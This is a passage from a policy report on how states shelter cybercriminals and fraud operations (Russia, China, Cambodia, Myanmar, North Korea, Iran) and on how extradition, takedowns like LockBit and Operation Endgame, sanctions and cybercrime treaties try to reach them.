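The Philippines has had more success. In 2024 its government banned the offshore gambling companies that had served as cover for fraud centres, and the Commission credits it with significant progress. Some bosses still escaped punishment, reportedly with help from local officials and police.

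### Did China's crackdown push the fraud towards Americans?

At first, the compounds mainly defrauded Chinese victims, who lost more than $500 million to pig butchering in the first eight months of 2019. China responded by imposing bank controls, monitoring social media and pressing its neighbours to close compounds. The Commission argues that because China acted mainly against groups that defrauded Chinese citizens, other groups learned that foreigners were a safer target.

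The Commission traces the lesson partly to two events in 2021. In March, Chinese police released a video of dozens of men arrested for fraud in Myanmar, chanting "Chinese don't scam Chinese". Later that year, China's highest court issued an opinion on fraud committed from abroad against people inside the country. The wording seemed to leave out foreign victims. According to the Commission, gangs began targeting foreigners almost at once, and some adopted the chant as a motto.

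Commissioner Reva Price told Congress in March 2026 that losses to online fraud in 2024 fell by about 30% in China and rose by about 40% in the United States, according to The Record's *US official accuses China of supporting, exploiting cyber scam crisis*. These figures are weak evidence of what caused the shift. The bank controls could have reduced losses in China without any raids abroad. American totals depend on how many victims report their losses and which frauds an agency includes. In July 2025 the Commission put American losses to such fraud in 2024 at no less than $5 billion. It raised that to no less than $10 billion in March 2026, when it had a new government estimate.

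The timing also makes it harder to attribute the change in victims to the court's opinion alone. Compounds were already turning to foreigners during the pandemic, when they replaced Chinese staff with trafficked workers from dozens of countries. Many of the new workers presumably could not write convincing messages in Chinese, so the gangs would have had another reason to change victims.

Recruitment provides better evidence of the displacement. After crackdowns led by China, gangs in Shwe Kokko began advertising for people who spoke English, according to a 2025 Institute of Peace report that the Commission cites. Fraud centres in Laos have recruited many English-speaking Indians since 2024. Operators would have little use for these workers unless they were targeting English speakers. China's crackdown therefore probably contributed to the displacement, but nobody has measured how much of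 the American loss it accounts for.

The gangs still rob Chinese people. DeSombre said Beijing's recent pressure was largely a response to compounds targeting Chinese nationals. He also thought that by targeting people from more countries, the gangs had unintentionally given more governments a reason to help close the compounds.

The crackdown may also have moved some of the crime back into China. Chinese authorities prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud in 2024, and ordinary participants usually serve a few months to a few years. The Commission reports that some former compound workers, who struggle to find other jobs, now run small frauds from apartments in Chinese cities. They target only foreigners, a practice known in Chinese as "foreigner butchering". Police in Jiangxi province arrested four men who had defrauded Japanese victims, and some social media users praised them as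 "anti-Japanese heroes".

China's highest court closed the apparent gap in July 2024, when it said that defrauding people abroad is also a crime. At least 40 such cases have reached Chinese courts in recent years. But foreign victims rarely complain to Chinese police, so prosecutors seldom have good evidence. Russian prosecutors face the same difficulty with foreign victims of ransomware. China has at least run campaigns telling its citizens that scamming foreigners is illegal.

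Beijing answers such criticism by pointing to its record, which includes severe punishments. Xinhua's *China's efforts to combat telecom and online fraud yield remarkable results* (2026) reports foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian's response to a question about the execution of four leaders of the Bai family, who had run a criminal group in northern Myanmar. Lin said that China had worked with Myanmar and other countries to eradicate online fraud and would "jointly root out" what remained. His defence was general and did not address the claim about American victims.

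China Daily, a state newspaper, cites a police figure of about 58,000 fraud suspects transferred to China since 2025. The Commission, also citing the police ministry, puts the number of Chinese nationals sent home from Southeast Asian fraud centres in 2025 at just over 8,000. Either most of the transfers took place in 2026, or the two totals are for different things.

The Commission says Chinese criminal groups have had "at a minimum, implicit backing" from parts of the government. One of its examples is She Zhijiang, a convicted criminal who founded the development at Shwe Kokko. Chinese embassy officials attended the signing ceremony, and state-owned companies won building contracts, but China issued a warrant for She in 2022. These facts are also consistent with officials wanting to show progress on foreign investment and not looking closely at the investor.

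Not all American critics of Beijing go as far as the Commission. The House Select Committee on China's *Crime, Corruption, and Power* (2026) blames Chinese governance and enforcement and rejects claims of direct state control or a state-backed conspiracy. Yet the committee's chairman called China's failure to act "deliberate" in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. Showing that the failure was deliberate would require evidence of what officials knew and decided. Police who put their own citizens first, as most do, could also produce unequal enforcement.

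### China's contract hackers

The Chinese state also buys hacking from private companies. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of one such company, i-Soon, and two police officers who had allegedly directed some of its work. The prosecutors said i-Soon charged China's security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into, and that it sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and tried to sell the results to the agencies.

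In this arrangement, a Chinese agency allegedly pays hackers for stolen information, whereas a Russian officer is paid to ignore hacking. The Chinese government denies sponsoring hackers. In August 2026, American authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used. Lin replied that the allegations lacked evidence and that the United States was the largest hacking power, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026).

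### North Korea steals for itself

In 2021 American prosecutors charged three alleged members of North Korea's military intelligence agency with trying to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion. The prosecutors said the defendants had at times worked from China and Russia.

In the largest theft, on 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several employees to approve each transfer. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and then altered the web page on which Bybit's employees approved transactions. The page displayed a routine transfer, but the employees were signing an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet.

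The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. By then the hackers were converting the money and spreading it over thousands of addresses. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said investigators could still trace about 69% of the funds, had lost track of about 28% and had frozen less than 4%. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so investigators can often follow stolen money that they cannot seize.

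Estimates of how much North Korea has stolen vary because investigators attribute different thefts to it. A monitoring team set up by eleven countries counted $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Chainalysis estimated $2.02 billion for all of 2025 and at least $6.75 billion in total. South Korea's central bank estimates the North's annual economic output at around $30 billion, so $2 billion a year would be a substantial gain for the state.

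North Korea also earns money by placing computer programmers with foreign companies under false names. The monitoring team estimated that they brought in $350 million to $800 million in 2024. An American accomplice typically receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to be in the United States. Christina Chapman, who ran a "laptop farm" of this kind in Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

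These schemes need shelter in other countries. The monitoring team found North Korean computer workers in at least eight countries, with between 1,000 and 1,500 of them in China. A UN resolution had required all member states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. UN experts used to report on such violations, but Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in March 2024, so the eleven countries set up the monitoring team.

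Some of the money North Korea steals passes through businesses that also serve other criminals. In 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with laundering more than $100 million in cryptocurrency, most of it from a North Korean theft. The US Treasury later found that Cambodia's Huione Group had handled at least $37 million from North Korean thefts, as well as money from investment fraud. The fraud compounds and the North Korean state therefore shared a launderer, but this doesn't show that they planned their crimes together.

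### Iranian hackers and ransomware affiliates

In August 2024 the FBI and other American agencies described an Iranian group that worked for both the state and criminals. Security companies call it Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten. The group stole sensitive information for the Iranian government from organisations in countries such as Israel and Azerbaijan. It also gave affiliates of three ransomware operations, including ALPHV, access to networks it had broken into. It helped them lock the victims' computers and plan the extortion, and received a percentage of the ransom.

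The hackers did not tell their ransomware partners that they were in Iran, and they apparently did not tell their own government about the partnership. They worried that the government might notice their cryptocurrency transfers, so the American agencies judged that it had probably not approved the ransomware work. On this evidence, Iran was sheltering state hackers who had a private business it may not have known about.

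An earlier Iranian case shows looser limits than Russia's. In 2022 American prosecutors charged three Iranians with extorting organisations including a domestic violence shelter. The US Treasury linked the men to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but the indictment did not allege that they acted for the state, and it listed victims inside Iran. A Justice Department official blamed the Iranian government for creating a "safe haven". But the government may only have failed to supervise its contractors.

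A later programme openly mixed money and politics. In 2025 the security company Morphisec described Pay2Key.I2P, a ransomware-as-a-service operation that it linked to Fox Kitten. The operators offered affiliates 80% of the ransom, instead of the usual 70%, for attacking Iran's enemies, and claimed to have collected more than $4 million in four months. The bonus suggests a political aim, but it is not evidence of whether the state paid for it or the operators wanted to attract affiliates during Iran's war with Israel in June 2025.

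### Comparison with Russia

| Country | Who profits | Whom the criminals spare | What the state controls | What outside pressure has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Gangs and corrupt officers | Mostly Russia and its neighbours | Whom to arrest, and occasional tasks | Some arrests, few of them lasting |
| Cambodia | Compound owners and, reportedly, well-connected partners | Increasingly, Chinese victims | Licences, police, borders | Many raids and Chen's transfer, but few arrests of patrons |
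| Myanmar | Compound owners, militias and the army | Increasingly, Chinese victims | Little in the border areas | Demolitions and relocation |
| China (fraud at home) | Small groups of fraudsters | Chinese victims | Police, banks and courts | A clearer law, with limited enforcement |
| North Korea | The state | No country that is known to be off limits | The hackers and their targets | Sanctions and some frozen funds, while thefts continue |
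| Iran | Hackers and their affiliates | No consistent rule | Spying, but perhaps not the ransomware | Charges and sanctions, with no known Iranian prosecution |

Russian ransomware groups spare the region where they live. Compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia have come to favour victims outside China. In both cases, the criminals avoid the people whose police are most able to reach them. A foreign government with enough influence can therefore obtain some of the protection that Russian criminals give Russia. But if it demands protection only for its own citizens, the gangs can comply by robbing people from other countries.

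China had a degree of influence over Cambodia and Myanmar that no foreign government has over Moscow. It borders Myanmar, invests heavily in both countries and can offer their governments help with security. The Commission argues that Beijing used the fraud crisis to put its police into the region. Thailand let Chinese officers take part in cross-border operations in 2025, after resisting a Chinese police presence for years.

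Compounds are also easier to attack than ransomware gangs. Police can surround a casino, cancel its licence and demolish it, and the boss loses an investment. But the operators can rent another building if their patrons stay in place. Cambodia and Myanmar have so far acted mainly against buildings and workers, which harms the patrons less than arresting them would.

Pressure on North Korea's government is least likely to work, because the government would have to give up its own income. China and Russia, which host the computer workers, could send them home without losing much, and the UN resolution already requires it.

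## How far can other countries' police reach into a safe haven?

Foreign investigators can often identify a suspect in Russia from abroad, and prosecutors can charge him in their own countries. But they need Russian police to arrest him there. Many cases therefore stall for years, until the suspect travels to a country that will hand him over. In the meantime, foreign authorities can target his servers and money and try to expose his identity.

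### The case against Denis Obrezko

Denis Obrezko, a programmer from the Samara region, worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017. According to RFE/RL's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, his case began in mid-2024, when a private company, believed to be Microsoft, told the FBI that someone was attacking American and European companies and government agencies. In September, Dutch experts discovered that an intruder had used a stolen browser cookie to get into a police employee's email account. The intruder could see contact details for as many as 64,000 police staff.

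The FBI followed the attackers' fake email addresses to other addresses, and from there to cryptocurrency payments. One payment led to an internet provider in Samara. The address used for the payments was linked to a Google account in Obrezko's name. He had used that account and his Russian phone number to register with PayPal and social media sites. Investigators could do all this without Russian help. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future told RFE/RL that the investigators seemed to have pieced together a series of small errors.

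In an affidavit, the FBI accuses Obrezko's employer, Yutek, of stealing emails for the Russian government. The case concerns alleged espionage rather than ransomware, but the police work is much the same. Obrezko has pleaded not guilty.

Once investigators identify a suspect, American prosecutors can seek charges and an arrest warrant, and keep both secret. They can also ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find the suspect and hold him pending extradition. Each country decides what legal force to give the notice, so Russian police can ignore it.

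If Obrezko had stayed in Samara, the case would probably have gone no further. The United States and Russia have no extradition treaty, and the Russian constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. The United States could have asked Russia to try him, but the request might have ended up with the FSB, Obrezko's former employer, as Belan's case suggests. Some European courts can try a defendant in his absence, but they cannot make him serve the sentence.

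Obrezko was arrested after he left Samara. In May 2025 the Dutch government and Microsoft publicly described the hacking group without naming any individuals. A few hours later, according to the affidavit, he emailed an associate to arrange a meeting. Even if the reports had alarmed him, he evidently felt safe enough to fly to the Thai island of Phuket on 31 October. Sharman, Regan and Lyngaas reported for CNN that Thai police and the FBI arrested him within a week.

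Bart van den Berg, who had worked on the case at the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, suggested to RFE/RL that Obrezko might have overestimated how much the Russian state would protect him. Any protection he had depended on Russian officials, who had no authority over Thai police.

### Arrests during travel

Other countries extradited three Russians, including Obrezko, to the United States on cybercrime charges in the summer of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). In November, Italy sent the Kazakh suspect Roman Khlynovskiy there.

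| Suspect | Nationality | Extradited from | Alleged crime | First appearance in an American court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Obrezko | Russian | Thailand | Hacking companies and government agencies | June 2026 |
| Searzhudin Aktulayev | Russian | Cyprus | Sending malware to freelance workers | 31 August 2026 |
| Sergei Filimonov | Russian | Georgia | Taking over bank accounts | 4 September 2026 |
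| Roman Khlynovskiy | Kazakh | Italy | Extorting hospitals and schools | 16 November 2026 |

Prosecutors accuse Aktulayev and others of using about 255 fake accounts on a freelancing website to send malicious files to some 80,000 users in 2016 and 2017. He apparently became less cautious about travelling while the charges still stood, and Cypriot police arrested him in May 2025, about eight years after the alleged attacks. His extradition took another 15 months.

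Filimonov's case moved faster. A grand jury indicted him in November 2025, and by the following September he had pleaded not guilty in an Atlanta court. Prosecutors say his group bought search advertisements that led bank customers to fake login pages (Warminsky, 2026, *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US*). The FBI had identified at least 19 victims, with confirmed losses of about $14.6 million. Police in Georgia and Estonia helped with the investigation and arrest.

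Khlynovskiy's alleged group used the INC and Lynx ransomware and demanded more than $500 million in total, according to the US Department of Justice. The group boasted of holding more than 70 million health records. Khlynovskiy, who is not Russian, is the only one of the four accused of taking part in ransomware extortion. None of the four is accused of leading a large ransomware programme like REvil or LockBit.

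FBI director Kash Patel presented the Italian case as part of a wider success. He counted 157 extraditions and 84 other transfers of custody over 21 months, up 121% and 71% respectively. But these figures cover fugitives in general, and he did not say how many were hackers. RFE/RL reports that arrests of Russian hackers abroad were common until 2021 and have been rarer since. One likely reason is that Russians have found it harder to travel to Europe since the invasion of Ukraine. Three extraditions in one summer could mark a recovery, but three is too few to be sure.

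Arrests during travel tend to catch suspects who think nobody has identified them, who have family abroad, or who want to holiday outside Russia. A gang leader who knows he is wanted can stay at home or travel only to countries that are unlikely to arrest him.

### How Russia answers

In 2013, Russia's Foreign Ministry warned citizens who suspected American authorities were after them not to travel to countries that might extradite them to the United States. Russian officials have accused Washington of "hunting" Russians, and they complained more loudly in 2014, when Moscow called the capture of Roman Seleznev a kidnapping. American agents had taken Seleznev, a card thief and the son of a Russian member of parliament, from the Maldives to the American territory of Guam.

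American courts tried him anyway. The US Supreme Court had decided years earlier that even a forcible abduction does not prevent a trial. *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime* (Wang, 2024) describes that case, in which US drug enforcement agents abducted a Mexican after informal talks with Mexico failed. The ruling is little use against a suspect in Russia, where an abduction would be extremely dangerous and could cause an international crisis.

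When a country arrests a Russian wanted elsewhere, Moscow may file a competing extradition request, and that country must then choose between the two. Yevgeny Nikulin, whom the United States wanted for hacking LinkedIn, was arrested in the Czech Republic in October 2016. Russia also requested him, over a much smaller online theft. The Czech justice minister chose the United States, but only about 17 months after the arrest.

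Alexander Vinnik's case took even longer. Greek police arrested him in 2017 over the cryptocurrency exchange BTC-e, which American prosecutors accused of laundering billions of dollars. France, Russia and the United States all requested his extradition, and Vinnik said he would rather go to Russia. Greece sent him to France in 2020, and he reached an American court in 2022. In both cases, the Russian request may have helped delay the American trial but did not prevent it.

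Russia can also bargain for a suspect after his extradition or conviction. In August 2024, Russia and Belarus released 16 prisoners, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, and Western countries released eight. Two of the eight were hackers:

- Seleznev had received 27 years in prison and served about ten.
- Vladislav Klyushin, an IT entrepreneur linked to the Kremlin, had received nine years for trading shares on stolen company information. He had spent less than three and a half years in custody since his arrest in Switzerland.

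In February 2025 the United States released Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty but had not yet been sentenced, around the time Russia freed the American teacher Marc Fogel.

An exchange can even happen before the suspect reaches the United States. French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025. The Americans suspected him of belonging to a network that attacked companies and federal agencies with ransomware. According to Charter 97's *Moscow And Paris Exchange Frenchman Vinatier For Russian Kasatkin* (2026), a Paris court ordered his extradition that October.

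France never sent Kasatkin to the United States. In January 2026 it returned him to Russia in exchange for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher. A Russian court had sentenced Vinatier to three years under the country's "foreign agent" laws, according to The Record's *Basketball player arrested for alleged ransomware ties freed in Russia-France prisoner swap*. *French Researcher Back in France After Prisoner Swap With Russia* (Touitou and Cornu, 2026) notes that Paris and Moscow had both signalled they were ready to resume dialogue. France thus used a suspect in an American case to free one of its own citizens. A court may now never rule on the American allegations against Kasatkin.

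It is sometimes unclear whether a release is part of an exchange. In October 2026 Russia freed Stephen Hubbard, a 74-year-old American, soon after Montenegro released Mikhail Zvinchuk, a Russian war blogger whom the United States accuses of election interference. A former American ambassador and others suggested the releases were connected, but Russia and the United States denied it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Deny That American Hubbard Was Released in Exchange for Russian* (2026).

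These exchanges give Russia a reason to imprison foreigners it can trade. They also give well-connected hackers some hope, but no guarantee, of an early return. Nikulin received a seven-year sentence in 2020, and the United States did not deport him until 2023. In 2019 Russia tried to get another card trader, Aleksei Burkov, from Israel while holding a young Israeli woman on a minor drugs charge. Israel extradited Burkov to the United States anyway.

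### Operation Endgame

Police who can't arrest criminals in a safe haven may still be able to seize their servers. Criminals often rent servers in Western Europe and North America, where connections are fast and hosting companies are plentiful, and police there can seize them with an ordinary court order. Action against criminals' tools, money and reputation is known as disruption.

Operation Endgame, which Europol helps to coordinate, has targeted the people who supply ransomware groups with tools and services. Its first round, in May 2024, went after droppers, programs that get onto a victim's computer and then install other malware. Police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 internet domains and arrested four people, one in Armenia and three in Ukraine. According to Europol, one main suspect had earned at least €69 million in cryptocurrency by renting out infrastructure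 to ransomware gangs.

German authorities also published the names and photographs of eight suspects, among them Fyodor Andreev, whose arrest Russian media later reported. The police added videos, partly in Russian, hinting that they knew more than they had published. They presumably wanted to make gang members distrust one another.

In early 2025, investigators questioned or detained customers of a dropper called SmokeLoader, whom they had identified from a seized database. That May, police took down about 300 more servers and sought the arrest of 20 people. In a third large round in November 2025, they took down more than 1,000 servers, and Greek police arrested the main suspect behind a program for controlling other people's computers.

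The May 2025 round also shows the limits of foreign police's reach. American prosecutors unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a Moscow resident they accuse of leading the development of malware called Qakbot. The FBI had dismantled Qakbot's network in 2023, sending infected computers a file that removed the malware. Prosecutors say that Gallyamov and his associates then switched to other ways of getting into companies. The Americans moved to confiscate more than $24 million in cryptocurrency from him but could not arrest him.

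### The LockBit takedown

The operation against LockBit, then the most active ransomware programme, went further because police got inside its systems. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and partners from several other countries took over the site where LockBit published stolen data and the control panel its affiliates used to manage attacks. They seized 34 servers and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police arrested two suspects in Poland and Ukraine.

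The agency kept the design of LockBit's site instead of replacing it with a police notice, as in an ordinary seizure. It used the site to publish information about the gang, including the countdown clocks that LockBit had used to frighten victims. Affiliates who logged in found a message telling them that police had their chats and details of their victims. The agency also reported finding data that victims had paid LockBit to delete, which gave future victims a reason not to pay.

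The seizure also helped earlier victims. Police recovered more than 1,000 decryption keys at first, and by June the FBI said it had over 7,000. A company that had kept its locked files could ask for help recovering them.

LockBit's leader was able to put up a new site within days because he was free and had copies of what he needed. In May, the British, American and Australian governments named him as Dmitry Khoroshev and imposed sanctions on him. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. American prosecutors charged him with 26 offences, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

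The authorities had more success with people outside Russia. In August 2024 Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, a Russian-Israeli citizen accused of writing software for LockBit, and extradited him to the United States the following March. Investigators had found login details for LockBit's systems on his computer.

### Sanctions, rewards and public naming

The sanctions against Khoroshev freeze any property he has in the countries that imposed them and forbid those countries' citizens to deal with him. An American company that pays him a ransom may be breaking the law, even if it does not know who is behind the attack. That risk can make victims, insurers and ransom negotiators less willing to pay.

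A gang can get around sanctions by hiding its identity. After the United States sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, its members repeatedly changed the names of their ransomware, according to the National Crime Agency. At least one member later worked as a LockBit affiliate. Sanctions on a person have little effect at home if his money is in cash, cryptocurrency or Russian property.

A reward could tempt an associate to talk, and criminals often know things that police do not. It works best with someone who can leave Russia or already lives elsewhere, because an informant who stayed could face a treason charge, as Mikhailov did. The information may still be of little use, because police already know who Khoroshev is and which city he comes from but have no way to arrest him.

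When police publicly name a criminal, he loses the anonymity that also protects him from rivals, thieves and corrupt officers looking for someone to rob. Partners may avoid him, and travel may become dangerous. But naming him also warns him, so police lose the chance to surprise him at an airport. They gain most from publicity when a suspect is unlikely to travel, and from secrecy when he travels regularly.

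### The Budapest Convention

The main treaty on cooperation against cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2001. It had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Parties must outlaw a common set of offences, such as online fraud and breaking into computers, and give their police powers to preserve and search digital evidence.

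The treaty's longest part covers help between countries, as Bartoli (2025) explains in *Cybersecurity and the Fight against Cybercrime*. Each party keeps a contact point open day and night, so that police in one country can quickly ask another to preserve data before a criminal or a hosting company deletes it. This help matters in operations like Endgame, where the servers are in many countries.

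The treaty is weaker on extradition. A party may refuse on grounds allowed by its own law or its other treaties. If it refuses only because the suspect is its citizen, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting country asks. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute. The prosecutors must assess the evidence honestly, but the country does not have to convict the suspect or hand them over.

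None of this binds Russia. It helped prepare the convention but became the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia objected to a provision that lets investigators obtain data stored abroad if someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees. Alexander Seger, a former official of the convention's committee, says Russia misread it.

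### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia proposed a treaty of its own, and after long negotiations and many changes, the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It is therefore not yet in force, and the United States has not signed it.

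The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Cambodia have signed but not ratified. Meduza reported in August that the Russian government planned to send the treaty to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations whose content was still unknown.

Even if Russia and the United States both ratified the UN cybercrime convention, Russia could refuse to extradite Khoroshev to the United States. Extradition under the convention depends on the law of the country receiving the request, and Russian law forbids the surrender of citizens. As under the Budapest Convention, Russia would then have to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the Americans asked. Those prosecutors could decide that the evidence was too weak, as they did with most of the accusations against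 REvil.

Russia could also refuse on political grounds. Under a clause of the convention, reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal, a country has no duty to extradite if it has "substantial grounds for believing" that the real purpose of a request is to punish someone for a reason such as political opinion or nationality. Russian officials already describe American arrests as a hunt for Russians, so they could plausibly invoke the clause. But the clause also protects exiled critics of Russia, because without it Russia could use the treaty to demand their extradition. Early drafts of the treaty covered "extremism" and "subversion".

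A country can refuse a request for evidence if it believes that helping would harm its sovereignty or security. Countries are required to help only with serious crimes, those with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC &amp; UNCC)*. A paper from the Russian Foreign Ministry describes a draft law that would regulate how Russia preserves data for foreign authorities and stop Russian internet providers from answering foreign requests directly, so Russian officials would control what foreign investigators received.

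The convention does let one party take another to the International Court of Justice for ignoring its duties, if negotiation and arbitration fail. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* suggests that this might offer a new way to bring disputes about Russian cyber operations before the court. However, a country can opt out of this clause when it ratifies, as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done. If Russia does the same, other countries won't be able to use the clause against it.

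### The duty not to let territory be used

Another rule deals more directly with safe havens. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Russians and Americans, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts using computers. The General Assembly then called on all states to follow the group's recommendations. A second group explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps to end it, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

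This norm appears to fit ransomware gangs in Russia well, because foreign police have named the suspects and Moscow can hardly say it does not know about them. But the experts described the norm as voluntary. It also refers to "internationally wrongful acts", a term lawyers normally use for breaches of international law by states. A private gang's extortion of a hospital is a crime, but it may not be an internationally wrongful act unless a state is responsible for it.

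An older and broader principle is that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice held this in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters. Lawyers call this obligation due diligence. Finland and the Netherlands, among others, consider it binding in cyberspace, but Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of this kind.

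Even if the stricter view is correct, due diligence only requires a state to try to stop the harm. Russia could satisfy it by shutting down a gang's servers or trying its members at home, without handing anyone over. If Russia did nothing, the injured state could respond with measures such as sanctions, which Western governments already use. Wang points out that international society has no central authority to enforce such rules. No treaty or norm gives American or German police the right to enter Voronezh and arrest Khoroshev.

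## Is state shelter what keeps cybercrime from being eradicated?

Two years after police took over LockBit's websites, its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev, was still free in Russia. LockBit was still the world's fourth most active ransomware programme, with 163 claimed victims in three months, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). State shelter helps keep ransomware going, but so do insecure software and victims who pay, and some gangs do well in countries whose police arrest them.

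### One haven can resupply the rest

The argument for blaming shelter is that a haven works like the reservoir of a disease. When police seize a gang's servers, the people in the haven keep their skills, contacts and much of their money. They rent new servers and recruit new affiliates, including in countries whose police have just arrested the old ones. Police elsewhere must keep making arrests as long as the haven exists.

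Lumma, for example, is a password-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. Microsoft and several police forces disrupted it in May 2025, but Recorded Future found that by 29 August the developers were advertising updates on a criminal forum again. One forum user thought the developers were probably safe because they were in Russia, even if they had to give officials a share of their income.

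In principle, a single haven could be enough to sustain cybercrime, because distance matters little online. If Russia began arresting its ransomware developers, some might move to another country that left them alone. But a gang also needs skilled programmers, reliable connections and somewhere to turn cryptocurrency into cash, so Transnistria might be a poor replacement for Russia even if it kept foreign police out.

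LockBit's recovery is also less complete than its ranking suggests. Before the police operation, it accounted for 20–30% of all victims named on ransomware groups' sites. Two years later, in early 2026, its share was about 8%, and Check Point Research warns that some of those victims may be recycled or invented. Khoroshev's freedom probably made this partial comeback possible.

### How much ransomware comes from the haven?

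Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that more than 90% of the ransoms it could attribute to major types of ransomware since 2020 had gone to software designed to spare CIS countries. SC Magazine reported the figure after the June 2021 summit between Biden and Putin.

That figure describes the software, not where the criminals lived. The 90% would include an affiliate in Canada who used such software, or a developer elsewhere who had copied the code, and it leaves out ransoms that Chainalysis could not attribute. Still, it is good evidence that people with a reason to avoid the police in Russia and its neighbours wrote the most profitable ransomware of the time.

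No comparable figure seems to exist for today, and Chainalysis (2026) does not repeat the calculation in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. The next best evidence is who runs the leading programmes. Qilin, Akira, The Gentlemen and LockBit together claimed 41% of all listed victims in the first quarter of 2026, and all four have some connection to Russian-speaking criminals. The suspected leaders of Qilin and LockBit appear to live in Russia. Check Point Research describes The Gentlemen as Russian-speaking and links Akira to the methods of Conti.

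Russian speakers therefore still seem to lead the market, but this cannot be converted into a share of ransoms. A listed victim may have paid nothing, and a Russian-speaking criminal may live outside Russia. More than 60 smaller groups, many of them little known, accounted for the other 59% of victims.

Ransomware groups also differ in which countries they spare. Recorded Future reported that ransomware operators were blocking attacks on the BRICS countries. Yet Brazil, a BRICS member, accounted for 8.6% of LockBit's victims in early 2026 and 6% of The Gentlemen's. Either these two programmes have no such ban or their affiliates ignore it.

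### Did the Budapest Convention reduce attacks?

If a lack of cooperation between countries sustains cybercrime, attacks should fall when countries begin to cooperate. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) tested this for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Criminals sometimes use these attacks for extortion.

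The researchers had records of attacks on computers in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers had forged random return addresses. A victim's computer answers the forged addresses, so researchers can identify victims by collecting the stray replies.

The Budapest Convention took effect on different dates in different countries. Hui and colleagues compared attacks on each country before and after the treaty took effect there with attacks on countries where it was not in force. They measured the number of addresses attacked per internet-connected computer. They adjusted for each country's long-term trend, events that affected all countries on the same day, and differences such as income and domestic cybercrime laws.

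Countries that enforced the treaty had at least 11.8% fewer attacks on average, but the result depended on how fully they cooperated. Countries can exempt themselves from parts of the treaty by making reservations when they join, and 12 of the 23 enforcing countries had done so. Attacks fell by up to 68.7% in countries without reservations, according to a summary by HKUST, Hui's university in Hong Kong. Countries with reservations on international cooperation saw no such fall. One reservation that mattered was to the duty to preserve stored data for foreign investigators.

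The effect also seems to have grown over time. Converted into percentages, the study's estimates are as follows:

| Comparison | Change in attacks |
|---|---|
| First year of enforcement | 19% fewer |
| Second year | 24% fewer |
| Third year | 38% fewer |
| Fourth year | 67% fewer |
| Countries that began enforcing in 2006, compared with countries that did not enforce | 44% fewer |

The estimate for the fourth year depends on the few countries that joined early enough to have four years of data. When the researchers split the results by calendar year, enforcing countries had about 28% more attacks in 2004 and no clear difference in 2005. The reductions began only in 2006. A delay is plausible, since police need time to use new powers, but the effect varied more from year to year than a single average shows.

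Attacks also rose in countries that did not enforce the treaty. In one version of the model, these countries suffered more attacks when a larger share of their network connections went to enforcing countries. The likely reason is displacement, which China's campaign against fraud compounds also seems to have caused.

Displacement makes the treaty look more effective than it was worldwide. If two countries each suffer 100 attacks and ten of those move from the first to the second, the first ends up with 18% fewer attacks than the second, although its own attacks fell by only 10% and the total did not change. The researchers thought piecemeal enforcement would have an ambiguous deterrent effect at best.

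*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, used data from 62 countries for 2003 to 2007. It estimated that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country by between 15.81% and 24.77%. This is closer to the question of havens because it measures where attacks come from, although the attacker may be elsewhere and using a hijacked computer in that country.

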